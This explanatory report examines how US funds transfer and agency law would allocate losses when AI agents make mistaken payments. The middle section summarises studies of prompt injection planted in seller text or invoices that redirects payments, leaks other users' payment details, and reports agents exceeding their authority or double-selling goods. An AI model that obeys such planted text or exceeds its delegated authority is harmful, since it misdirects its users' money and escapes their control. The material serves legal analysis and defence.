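# Funds transfer law as a model for limiting financial harm from AI agents

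## How payments are ordered, and what changes when software orders them

Funds transfer law governs the payments that banks carry out on a customer's instruction. It determines when one party has paid another, what each bank involved owes, and who bears the loss when money leaves an account by mistake or through fraud. The United States has two main sets of these rules. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers wires and most transfers between businesses. All 50 states have adopted it in nearly identical form, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Regulation E, the federal rule that implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers electronic transfers to and from consumers' accounts.

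Software now gives some of these instructions. In March 2026, Banco Santander announced what it called the first live payment carried out end to end by an AI agent within a regulated banking framework (Dhaliwal, Gatto and Shah, *Agentic AI Use May Trigger Existing Consumer Finance Laws*, 2026). PYMNTS reports that by November Visa had a new version of its wallet for AI agents (*Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents*, 2026) and Mastercard had formed a partnership with OpenAI (*Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce*, 2026).

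Lawyers and software engineers use the word "agent" differently. From here on, "legal agent" means a person or organisation with authority to act for someone else, the principal, and "AI agent" means a program, built on an AI model, that takes actions for a user without approval of each step.

### The path of a payment

Suppose a bakery with an account at Bank A owes $480 to a flour mill with an account at Bank B. The steps below follow a similar case in the official comment to Article 4A, printed in the D.C. Code.

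1. The bakery instructs Bank A to pay $480 to the mill's account at Bank B. This instruction is a payment order. The bakery is its sender, Bank A is the receiving bank and the mill is the beneficiary. The bakery can send the order by letter, by telephone or electronically, and it can send it through a legal agent or a communication system.
2. Bank A checks that the order comes from the bakery. The two will normally have agreed on a security procedure for this, usually one that relies on codes or identifying numbers.
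3. Bank A executes the order by sending a payment order of its own to Bank B. If the two banks have no relationship, Bank A goes through an intermediary bank that has one with both. Once Bank A has executed the order, the bakery owes it $480, which Bank A normally collects by debiting the bakery's account.
4. Bank B accepts the order it has received. It does so by paying the mill, by notifying the mill of the credit, or by receiving payment from Bank A. At that moment Bank B owes the mill $480, and the bakery has paid its bill.

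The bakery pays by causing Bank B to owe the mill $480, and none of the bakery's property passes to the mill, as described in the drafters' prefatory note reprinted in the South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 251* (1996). Settlement, in which Bank A pays Bank B, can happen at the same time or later, depending on the system. The mill may therefore be able to spend its $480 before Bank B has received anything.

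Bank A has no invoice and no duty to find out whether the bakery owes $480, $4,800 or nothing. The definition of a payment order nearly rules out such checks, because an instruction qualifies only if it sets no condition on payment other than its timing. An instruction to pay the mill once the flour has arrived would fall outside Article 4A. The comment in the D.C. Code calls the bank's function "essentially mechanical in nature" and links this to the low price and high speed of transfers. A bakery may well give its AI agent conditions, such as paying only if the flour came and the price matches the quote. The AI agent has to apply these conditions itself and then send the bank an order that leaves them out, so the bank never learns of them.

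### The payment rails

Payment rails, the systems that carry payments, differ in who starts the payment. In a credit transfer, the payer tells its own bank to send money, as the bakery did. In a debit transfer, the payee, with the payer's permission, tells the payer's bank to send money, as an insurer does when it collects a monthly premium.

- Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs, carries large transfers one at a time and settles each as it goes through.
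- CHIPS is a privately run network for large transfers between banks.
- ACH, the automated clearing house, moves credits and debits in batches and carries most payroll deposits and direct debits.
- FedNow and the privately run RTP network carry credit transfers that reach the payee within seconds, at any hour.
- Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard pass a merchant's request for payment to the bank that issued the card.
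- Stablecoin networks move digital tokens, typically pegged to the dollar, from one holder to another on a blockchain, often with no bank in between.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, designed a protocol called x402 with AI agents in mind. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for retail banks, describes how it works. The agent requests a resource from a website, the server replies with a price and payment details, the agent returns a signed stablecoin payment, and the server verifies the payment and delivers the resource. Payment rails also differ greatly in finality, the point after which nobody can withdraw a payment without the recipient's consent or a legal claim.

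An AI agent can choose the payment rail as well as use it. The Atlanta Fed's *Big firms bet on agentic artificial intelligence in payments* (2025) describes software that picks among FedNow, real-time payments and ACH according to cost, speed or fraud risk and then starts the payment. This choice matters to the user's legal position because the rail helps determine which law applies. Representative Bill Foster, quoted in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026), gave it less weight, suggesting that it might be "sort of a side issue" between two agents that have already settled identity and authorisation.

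### Which law applies

The boundary between the two systems comes from a pair of exclusions. Article 4A gives way first. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 4A-108*, whose wording follows the uniform text, a transfer drops out of the article as soon as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act governs any portion of it. One consumer leg is enough to take the whole transfer out. (Remittances, which consumers send abroad, come back under Article 4A if they are not electronic fund transfers as the Act defines them.)

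Regulation E applies to transfers that someone starts electronically and that debit or credit a consumer's account. Wolters Kluwer's *General Coverage of Regulation E* defines an account as one set up primarily for personal, family or household purposes. Coverage depends on the purpose of the account rather than the payment, so a freelance designer who pays a supplier from a personal current account counts as a consumer.

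Regulation E also excludes transfers through Fedwire and similar systems used mainly between banks or businesses. The commentary in *§ 1005.3 Coverage*, from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, lists CHIPS and SWIFT among these systems. Article 4A therefore governs a consumer's wire transfer, a result that the CFPB has contested and the Consumer Bankers Association's *Facts Matter* defends. The Federal Reserve's Regulation J removes one source of doubt about Fedwire by applying Article 4A to every transfer over that system, even where the federal Act governs another portion of the same payment.

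Some payments fall under neither Article 4A nor Regulation E. Article 4A covers only credit transfers, so the ACH network's private rules govern when a business lets a supplier debit its account. Article 4A also excludes credit card payments, because the payer's instruction reaches the bank through the merchant. Regulation Z, under the Truth in Lending Act, governs consumers' credit cards. Stablecoin payments that no bank carries are outside Article 4A by definition, and Klungness, Arruda Rosenthal and colleagues write in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that Regulation E's protections have not reached them either. Wilson Sonsini's *Agentic Payments Playbook* does place certain instant payments under Article 4A, and instant payments from consumers' accounts meet Regulation E's definition.

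| Rail | From a business account | From a consumer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Fedwire, CHIPS | Article 4A | Article 4A |
| ACH credit | Article 4A | Regulation E |
| ACH debit | ACH rules and contract | Regulation E |
| FedNow, RTP | Article 4A | Regulation E |
| Debit card | Mainly card network rules and contract | Regulation E |
| Credit card | Mainly card network rules and contract | Regulation Z |
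| Stablecoin, no bank involved | Contract and general law | Contract and general law |

If an AI agent switches a household's bill payment from ACH to a stablecoin to save a few cents, the household loses Regulation E's protections for that payment, quite possibly without anyone noticing.

### How an AI agent differs from autopay

For decades, software has made payments without a person ordering each one. With autopay, a customer tells the bank or the biller to pay the electricity bill on the 15th of each month, and a program repeats that instruction until the customer cancels it. The payee and date are fixed, and the amount is either fixed or whatever the biller charges.

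A user gives an AI agent a goal instead of ordering each payment. The Consumer Bankers Association gives the example of a consumer who asks for bills to be paid as they arrive, in whatever order best suits the consumer's finances. The software decides whom to pay, how much, when and through which payment system. The white paper calls the consumer's authorisation "prospective and conditional". The consumer agrees beforehand, within certain parameters, and may learn of a particular payment only after it has gone out. Businesses already use such tools. Participants at the association's 2025 symposium mentioned heating and air-conditioning firms and logistics companies whose back-office AI manages vendor payments.

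The term "agent payment" has no settled definition yet. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), which records a meeting of industry participants in August 2026, includes the lack of a workable definition among the hurdles that still had no proposed solution. The white paper's narrow definition is the most useful for questions of loss. It excludes autopay and tools that advise a person who then pays. On that basis, an agent payment is one that an AI agent decides on and orders for a user who has not approved that particular payment.

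The first consequence of this definition is that consent becomes a matter of interpretation. Anyone can compare an autopay instruction with what the bank did, but a general instruction has gaps, and the AI agent fills them. Goodwin imagines an agent that books a connecting flight that meets every specification the user gave but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user hadn't ruled out such a short layover but would not have agreed to it.

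The other change is that the user is absent when the order goes out. A person paying through a bank's website sees the amount and the payee's name before confirming, and some people catch their own mistakes at that point. Payments made by an agent lack this check unless a designer adds it.

### Four test cases

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to pay a $480 invoice that is genuine and due, and the agent has access to the user's bank account. Four things can go wrong.

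- (a) The agent misreads the invoice and pays $4,800. The right payee now holds $4,320 too much.
- (b) The agent pays $480 twice. Each order is correct taken alone, and the error shows only when someone compares them.
- (c) The agent picks the wrong payee by its own error, say a company with a similar name. Nobody has cheated, and a stranger has the money.
- (d) The invoice file contains text, planted by a fraudster, that tells any AI agent reading it to pay a different account. The agent follows the text. This is prompt injection, and the fraudster never needed the user's password.

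Each case has a business version and a consumer version. In the business version, the bakery's agent pays the mill by ACH credit from a business account, so Article 4A applies. In the consumer version, a homeowner's agent pays a plumber by ACH from a personal account, so Regulation E applies. The facts are otherwise the same, so any difference in who bears the loss comes from the law.

In all eight versions, the bank receives an ordinary-looking order through the user's own channel, for a definite sum, to a beneficiary it can identify. A court or bank handling the dispute first asks whether the user authorised that order, and considers whether the user intended the result only in some situations. According to the drafters' note in the South Carolina General Assembly's act, Article 4A normally binds the sender to a payment order even if the sender issued it by mistake. The exception in the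 note is for banks that agreed to run a procedure for detecting errors and then failed to follow it. Regulation E similarly defines a transfer as "unauthorized" when someone other than the consumer starts it "without actual authority", so a consumer who types an extra zero has authorised the larger payment.

In another example from the same note, a customer orders a payment of $100,000, but the customer's bank instructs payment of $1,000,000 when it passes the order on. The bank can collect only $100,000 from the customer and must itself recover the other $900,000 from the beneficiary. The error in case (a) is also tenfold, but the bakery's own software makes it before the order reaches the bank, so under the ordinary rule the $4,800 order binds the bakery.

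Case (d) is the hardest to fit into the distinction, because the user authorised the agent to pay an invoice but did not authorise anyone to pay a thief. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between AI agents, lists "misuse under valid authorization" among the main unsolved problems, and the phrase also fits bank payments. Lawyers disagree about cases involving consumers. Goodwin reads Regulation E as presuming that a transfer is authorised once the consumer has handed over credentials, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer wanted. Klungness and colleagues consider it unresolved whether giving an AI agent access to an account counts as authorisation at all.

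The user may also have a claim against the agent provider, the company that supplies the software. Goodwin considers this dispute the more uncertain of the two because the payment statutes do not resolve it. Courts would have to apply common-law principles case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

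## How paying agents go wrong, and the evidence for it

An AI agent can make a payment its user did not want because it misreads the instruction, chooses badly among offers, acts beyond its authority or after that authority has ended, or repeats an order that seemed to have failed. A seller can also manipulate the agent with false text, and a thief can obtain the credentials it uses.

Of these causes, public research has often measured manipulation but almost never duplicate payments. We found no public figure for how often AI agents make mistaken payments in real use, or for what those mistakes cost. The closest published numbers measure other things. For example, *Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an estimate of over $3 million in transactions between AI agents on one platform that had no escrow, but that figure is unaudited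 and counts sales, not losses. The same survey identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of a payment system can cause harm in another, and marks some as more speculative because few studies demonstrate them directly.

The rates below therefore come from simulations and staged tests. These tests show which mistakes agents can make and under what conditions, but multiplying the rates by the number of users would not give a sensible estimate of losses.

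### Mistakes without an attacker

The most detailed evidence on honest mistakes comes from *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which simulated a second-hand marketplace. In it, 100 AI agents each traded for an invented user, with goods taken from eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, *BazaarBench* switched 20 of the agents to a different model and ran the market for another seven days. It did this in three separate markets with five models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

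The instructions told every agent to list only items it owned, but GPT-5.4-mini tried to list 22 items that were not in its stock, and GPT-5.5 tried to list eight. All five models also tried to promise one item to several buyers, 71 times in total. This second error has the same structure as the bakery's double payment in case (b).

In 141 of the 916 deals (15.4%) where a tested agent was the seller, the platform recorded a completed sale of an item that was unavailable or in worse condition than described. The rate is this high partly because the simulator does not reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer. A shop that reserves stock at checkout would prevent many of these failures.

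Pressure made the agents somewhat more likely to try to promise an item twice. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines to the instructions, such attempts rose by half, from 71 to 107, while the number of deals rose by about a third. Telling an agent to pay all the bills by Friday may have the same effect.

Agents also confirmed deals before the goods had arrived or anyone had inspected them. In the 30-day market that ran entirely on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agents tried this 519 times, and 321 of those cases ran to completion. The corresponding numbers for GPT-5.5 were 156 and 88. On a real platform that releases money on confirmation, a buyer's agent that confirms early gives up the easiest way to get the money back.

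None of this evidence covers simple misreading, such as paying $4,800 on a $480 invoice. The closest evidence is an earlier study of negotiation between agents, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which agents exceeded their buyers' budgets.

Agents seem to choose well among offers when the choice is simple and the sellers are honest. Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, asked a shopping agent for outdoor basketball shoes ten times, and it never put an irrelevant product first. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran 60 control trials with honest sellers on two agent platforms. The agent never chose the more expensive product that a dishonest seller promoted in later trials.

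Agents have more ways to choose badly in real markets. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market of restaurants and diners, partly to test whether agents favour an offer because of where it ranks or when it arrives. A test with two products on one page would probably miss that fault. Wang and colleagues describe Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded real goods for their users for a week. The project was partly a study of how the choice of model affected the deals users got. A user with a weaker model could lose money through worse deals, even if no single payment looked like a mistake.

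### Exceeded authority and repeated orders

An AI agent can stay within its budget and still exceed its authority. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 to rent a computer with read-only access. The order, the amount and the delivery receipt all pass their checks, but the computer comes with an administrator's credentials, so the agent can do far more than the user allowed. The agent can also keep this access after the user gets a refund, if nobody cancels the credentials.

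Zhu and Wang constructed these cases to test a control that withholds anything an agent buys until software has checked what it can do. In 60 basic test runs, the control accepted all 20 safe purchases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. These results don't show how often agents exceed their authority in practice.

An agent can make a duplicate payment when it cannot tell whether its first order arrived. Suppose the bakery's agent sends its $480 order and the connection drops before the bank replies. If the agent sends the order again, the mill may get $960, and if it does not, the mill may get nothing. Ordinary payment software usually handles this problem by attaching a unique number to each order so that the system receiving it can recognise a repeat. An AI agent may defeat this safeguard if it writes a new order instead of resending the old one.

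Zhu and Wang give each purchase a single-use permit and a key that lets the provider recognise the purchase. They prove that, under stated assumptions, a crash followed by a retry yields at most one usable purchase, and they tested the design at 20 simulated crash points. No public research yet appears to have measured how often agents pay twice.

### Manipulation by a seller's text

Much of the best evidence concerns Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which the parties sign mandates, which are digital records of what the user wants, what is in the cart and how to pay. The signatures prove that nobody altered the transaction after approval, but they do not protect the agent's earlier reasoning about what to buy, which draws on descriptions that sellers write.

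Debi and colleagues planted instructions in a product description and tested a shopping agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, and in six of them the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. The test covered only one model, one shopping task and ten trials, so it demonstrates the problem but gives only a weak estimate of how often it occurs.

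Louck and colleagues tested many more models and separated two kinds of manipulation. One kind is a command to the agent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model for AP2's sample agents, planted commands corrupted the cart in 56% of 50 trials. Some newer models mostly refuse such commands. Recent Claude Opus models followed a command to promote a product in about 4% of 90 scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models did so in 52% and 59%.

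The other kind gives the agent a false fact, for example about whether a cheaper product is still available. There is no command to refuse, and the agent's own reasoning leads it to the dearer product. These are some of the success rates:

| Model | Attack succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% | 63.4–81.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | 67.1% | 56.1–76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.9% | 51.2–71.6% |
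| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 50.0% | 42.8–57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.1% | 31.5–51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3% | 15.8–33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.2% | 0.2–6.5% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. Within Google's Flash-Lite line, the rate rose from 23% in version 2.5 to 73% in version 3.1, then fell to 50% in version 3.5. Claude Opus 5 did much better because it treated the seller's claim as something to check, which suggests that developers can train this behaviour. These rates do not cover the newer models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

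Louck and colleagues also ran scenarios on 27 models in which the seller's text stated something false about the payment, such as a higher price or a different payee. The scenarios with a different payee bear directly on case (d), the invoice that redirects a payment. In these, 634 carts would have paid the attacker's account. There were 24 such scenarios, so if each model faced each one once, the redirection worked in 634 of 648 attempts. Only Claude Opus 5 pointed such changes out to the user. The agents' task was hard because an honest seller may well use another company to collect its payments.

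The researchers also tested Google's consumer assistant. When they pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant rejected it in all eight trials. When the assistant fetched a web page containing such claims, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording, and in none of 12 when the page contained no false claims. A more expensive version of the assistant was misled in 11 of 13 trials. In one of the other two trials, it correctly identified the page as a test of planted text, so it could recognise the trick but did so inconsistently.

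Several features of these tests push the rates up. The researchers reworded their planted commands over three rounds, which raised the success rate against the cart from 14% to 56%. The sample agent also set none of the optional spending limits that AP2 offers. And the tests ended with recommendations and carts, so no real money moved. But real attackers can reword their text too, and a designer who builds on the sample agent starts with no limits set. AP2's security document, which Louck and colleagues quote, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on such limits to contain the damage.

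### Exposed and stolen credentials

The same experiments tested whether an agent would reveal other people's payment details. In Debi and colleagues' version, a dishonest user asked for them, and the agent exposed another user's data in two of ten trials. Louck and colleagues put the request in a seller's text instead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retrieved the other user's details in 32% of trials at first, and in 90% of 50 trials after two rounds of rewording.

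The leaked data was a label, such as a card's brand and last four digits, which would not by itself let anyone spend the money. The users were fictional. Google accepted the report as a moderate-severity bug, and the bug was still present when the researchers wrote up their results.

A thief who takes over a genuine agent may be harder to catch than one who imitates it. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026), a study from American Express's fraud risk group, tested a detection system on synthetic card transactions. The system caught 99.7% of impersonations but only 72.3% of takeovers. An agent that has been taken over still has the right identity and may stay within its limits, so the system can detect the takeover only from unusual behaviour. Ogunsusi notes that the system still needs testing on real agents' payments.

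### AI agents inside bank accounts

In October 2026, several large US banks said they were restricting AI agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi does not let third-party agents log into customers' accounts or carry out transactions. Bank of America was limiting access while it worked out who is liable for payments an AI agent authorises, and JPMorgan said it would block agents. In these statements, the banks described their policies and worries but did not report any incidents.

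Reports of what banks have seen come mainly from unnamed people. *Scoop*, a report by Mills (2026) for Axios, cites people familiar with the matter who said that major banks had detected third-party AI agents operating inside customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, which most banks' terms forbid. Mills repeated this point in an interview for CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts, and banks aren't happy*. This part of the story is plausible, since it requires only that customers share passwords.

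The sources also told Mills that some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The apparent independence is a weak inference, because sources in the same report said many banks cannot tell whether a user directed an agent's activity. On the record, Morgan Stanley said it had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms", and a Chase spokesperson said only that customers should not give their usernames and passwords to anyone. Mills does not give the number of accounts or mistaken payments, or the size of any losses.

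Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a customer's idle cash to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, according to an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (张, in *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了*). Paying 3% on these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half of their combined profit after tax. Their warnings about liability may be sincere, but the banks would have a reason to restrict even agents that never made a mistake.

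### Errors that repeat and spread

An AI agent that misreads how a supplier writes amounts will probably make the same mistake on that supplier's next invoice, whereas a person who misplaces a decimal point usually does it once. The agent can also pay a whole batch of invoices before anyone looks at the account.

Users of the same model are also exposed to the same faults. Louck and colleagues found that a single false claim changed the agent's choice in 59 of 60 trials on two agent platforms, and that all 17 Google models they tested were swayed at least some of the time. A dishonest seller can write a false claim once and mislead every agent with the same fault that reads the page.

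This changes the size of the worst loss even if the average stays the same. Suppose 10,000 users each have an agent pay a $480 invoice, and each payment has a 1% chance of going to the wrong party. The expected loss is 100 payments, or $48,000. If the errors are independent, the number of mistaken payments will nearly always fall between 70 and 130. If instead there is a 1% chance that a shared flaw will misdirect every payment, the expected loss is still $48,000, but there is a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $4.8 million.

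Real cases lie between these extremes. For *n* payments, each with error probability *p*, and a correlation of *ρ* between any two errors, the variance of the number of mistakes is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]. In the example, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 mistaken payments to about 100. A bank or agent provider that promises to cover its customers' losses would need to hold enough money for days with far more mistakes than average.

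The correlation is far from perfect. A text that works on most Gemini models may fail on Claude Opus 5, and on one model the success rate ranged from 44% in Russian to 100% in German, Spanish and Japanese. Losses would therefore spread less widely if users relied on a mix of models from different developers. Correlated fraud may also be easier to notice. If hundreds of agents suddenly pay the same unfamiliar account, a bank might see the pattern even though no single customer could.

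## When software's act counts as its user's act

Article 4A and Regulation E both start from whether the user authorised the payment, but neither explains how authority works when software gives the order. The answer has to come from the common law, the rules that judges have developed case by case. (Under Article 4A, an order that passed an agreed security procedure can bind the customer even without authority.)

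### Authority between people

Courts often rely on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law. Its main sections appear in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006). Under its definition, agency exists only if the principal agrees that another person will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents.

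A legal agent has actual authority to do something when the legal agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. No principal can spell out everything, so actual authority also covers reasonable ways of filling the gaps. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who must get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks FedEx at $150 over UPS at $100 and the postal service at $75. That choice is probably within the assistant's authority, because the employer stressed the urgency and set no budget. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, describe a similar errand with a $100 limit. An assistant who spends $150 has exceeded the authority given and owes the extra $50.

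Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. Private limits don't affect it. Suppose the bakery introduces its bookkeeper to Bank A as the person who sends its payments, but privately tells the bookkeeper never to send more than $1,000. A $4,800 order from the bookkeeper still binds the bakery. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the bakery fires the bookkeeper and doesn't tell the bank, the bookkeeper's next order may also bind the bakery.

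Ratification is a principal's approval, after the fact, of an act that someone did on the principal's behalf without authority. It makes the act as binding as if the authority had existed all along. A principal can ratify by conduct, for example if a bakery learns that its bookkeeper ordered too much flour without authority and bakes with it anyway. The principal must know the important facts and must accept the whole transaction or none of it.

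Article 4A applies the whole law of agency, including apparent authority, while Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer mentions only actual authority. A payment that breaks a private limit on the agent's authority can therefore bind a business but count as unauthorised when the payer is a consumer, unless the consumer had handed over a card or password, which triggers the furnishing exclusion.

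### Software as an "electronic agent"

An AI agent does not fit the Restatement's definition, because only a person can be a legal agent. The Restatement's comments treat computer programs as instruments of their users. Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to a relationship and does not fear liability, the law's main way of keeping legal agents within their authority. The assistant who overspent can pay back $50, but an AI agent has no money of its own, and courts cannot order software to pay damages, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out.

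State laws that predate AI agents already allow software to form contracts for its users. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is in force in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without a person's review. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If a bakery's AI agent orders flour from a mill's AI agent, the bakery can't escape the contract merely by proving that nobody there saw the order. Contract law normally requires an intention to be bound, and according to the official comment, that intention comes from the programming and use of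 the machine.

Section 14 does not hold the user to every result. It leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law, including the law of mistake. (A separate rule helps people who make errors when dealing with someone else's machine, but not the machine's own user.)

Section 3 of the Uniform Act also excludes transactions governed by most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including Article 4A. The official comment explains that funds transfers involve many parties besides those to the underlying contract. The Act therefore covers the bakery's contract to buy flour but not its order to Bank A to pay for it. The Act has no such exclusion for transfers under Regulation E, but it leaves other law in place, so it does not change the federal definition of an unauthorised transfer. A court could still borrow the Act's reasoning in a payment dispute.

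### Tool, hired company or something like an employee

Lawyers and scholars have fitted AI agents into these rules in three ways.

If an AI agent is treated as a tool, whatever it does is the user's own act, as if the user had typed the order. The official comment to the Uniform Act takes this view because a tool "has no independent volition of its own", so people are generally responsible for the results of the tools they use. Desai and Riedl also regard AI agents as tools. They would use agency law as a list of harms for designers to prevent, and would not apply its rules directly to software. A Canadian tribunal reached a compatible result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), when it rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised.

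Treating software as its user's tool is simple, but the 1999 comment assumes a program that works within preset instructions. It adds that AI might one day produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts to adapt the definition if that happens. Such programs now exist, but no one yet knows how far courts will adapt the definition.

On the provider reading, the user has in effect hired a company, and the AI agent is that company's tool. This meets the requirement that a legal agent be a person and gives the user someone with money to sue. Goodwin comes closest to this view. It discusses users' disputes with agent providers as disputes between principal and agent, and warns that a provider that follows the card networks' rules can still face claims that it exceeded its delegated authority. The reading would also address conflicts of interest. In an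 example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks for an item under $500. The AI agent buys it for $450, although another seller offers it for $425, because the provider has a deal with the more expensive seller. A human legal agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

It is hard to treat a provider as the user's legal agent because it becomes one only if it agrees to act for the user and under the user's control. Desai and Riedl expect its terms of service to resemble those of other software, which disclaim perfect operation. A company that sells accounting software doesn't become its customers' accountant. The case for treating the provider as an agent seems stronger when it holds the user's credentials and sends orders from its own servers than when it supplies a program that runs on the user's computer.

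On the analogy reading, courts would treat the software as if it were a legal agent, so acts beyond its instructions would not be the user's acts. The Coalition for Financial Ecosystem Standards' *Agentic Payments* (2026), a white paper written with Meta, takes a related approach, applying common-law ideas about principals and agents to AI payments and looking to mandates to define an AI agent's authority. Some scholars would go further and give sufficiently capable programs the legal status of agents. Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, uses agency law to identify problems of discretion, loyalty and unequal information, but doubts that the usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on systems that decide very fast and in ways nobody can interpret.

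The analogy probably matches what users expect. Someone who set a $500 limit will see a $4,800 payment as the software's doing. But between people, a legal agent who exceeds their authority pays for the loss, and software can't. If the user doesn't bear the loss either, the bank, the payee or the provider must, and the analogy alone doesn't determine which. A court would also need a substitute for the legal agent's "reasonable belief". The most workable one is probably what a reasonable person with the same instructions would have understood.

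### Amazon v. Perplexity

No US court appears to have decided whether a payment by an AI agent binds its user. The closest ruling of 2025 or 2026 concerns computer access. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet whose assistant can shop on Amazon. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts that a district judge barred the assistant from Amazon's site in March 2026, relying on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that sent messages through Facebook's site.

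The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the ban on August 4, 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains the reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" gains access without authorisation, and that word means a person. The assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The user was therefore the one who accessed Amazon's computers.

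This favours the tool reading over the provider reading, and providers will probably cite it when users try to blame them for a payment. It is a weak precedent for this. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and it wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The result depended on the browser's design, so it might differ for an AI agent that connects to a bank from the provider's servers. The court was also interpreting a statute with criminal penalties, where doubts favour the defendant, and it worried about making criminals of ordinary users, but neither concern arises in a dispute between a bank and its customer over $4,800.

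### The readings applied to the four cases

The table combines the provider and analogy readings because the test for authority is the same under both. It shows whether the user authorised each payment, leaving aside apparent authority.

| Case | AI agent as tool | Provider or software as legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) $4,800 instead of $480 | Yes | No, unless the misreading was reasonable |
| (b) $480 twice | Yes, both times | First payment only, unless the retry was reasonable |
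| (c) Payee with a similar name | Yes | No, unless the mix-up was reasonable |
| (d) Planted command | Unclear | No |

For the bakery, apparent authority removes most of these differences. The bakery connected the AI agent to its account, and Bank A does not know the instructions behind any particular order, so it can reasonably believe that an order for $4,800, or a second order for $480, has the bakery's authority. That would change if the bank had a copy of a mandate with a $500 limit.

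The readings also tend to give the same result when the payee is innocent. Suppose the AI agent orders $4,800 of flour by mistake and the mill delivers it. If the AI agent is a tool, the mistake is the bakery's own, and contract law rarely excuses a mistake that the other side had no reason to notice. If the AI agent or its provider counts as a legal agent, apparent authority binds the bakery. Either way, the outcome depends on what the mill should have noticed, and a mill that has sold the bakery $480 of flour every week for years might well have had reason to question a $4,800 order.

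By contrast, the law of mistaken payments determines whether a payee that has simply received too much money must return it. This applies to the mill in case (a) and the stranger in case (c), even if the bakery authorised the order.

Whether the AI agent is treated as a tool or as something like a legal agent matters more for the homeowner, because Regulation E's definition of an unauthorised transfer leaves out apparent authority. If the AI agent is a tool, the homeowner made the $4,800 payment and bears the loss unless the plumber returns the excess. If it resembles a legal agent, the payment may be unauthorised and the bank may have to refund it, unless the furnishing exclusion applies.

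The readings differ most on the hijacked agent in case (d), and the tool reading can support either result. A user has still authorised a payment to a thief if a forged letter fooled them into making it, but not if the thief broke into their computer and sent the order. Planted text partly resembles both, because it deceives the software as the letter deceives the user, and it gives an outsider control of the user's machine. Section 9 of the Uniform Act attributes an electronic record to a person only if it was "the act of the person", and the official comment mentions possible claims that a hacker intervened. The user could therefore win, but the bank would reply that nobody broke in, and that the user's own software produced the order from a file the user gave it.

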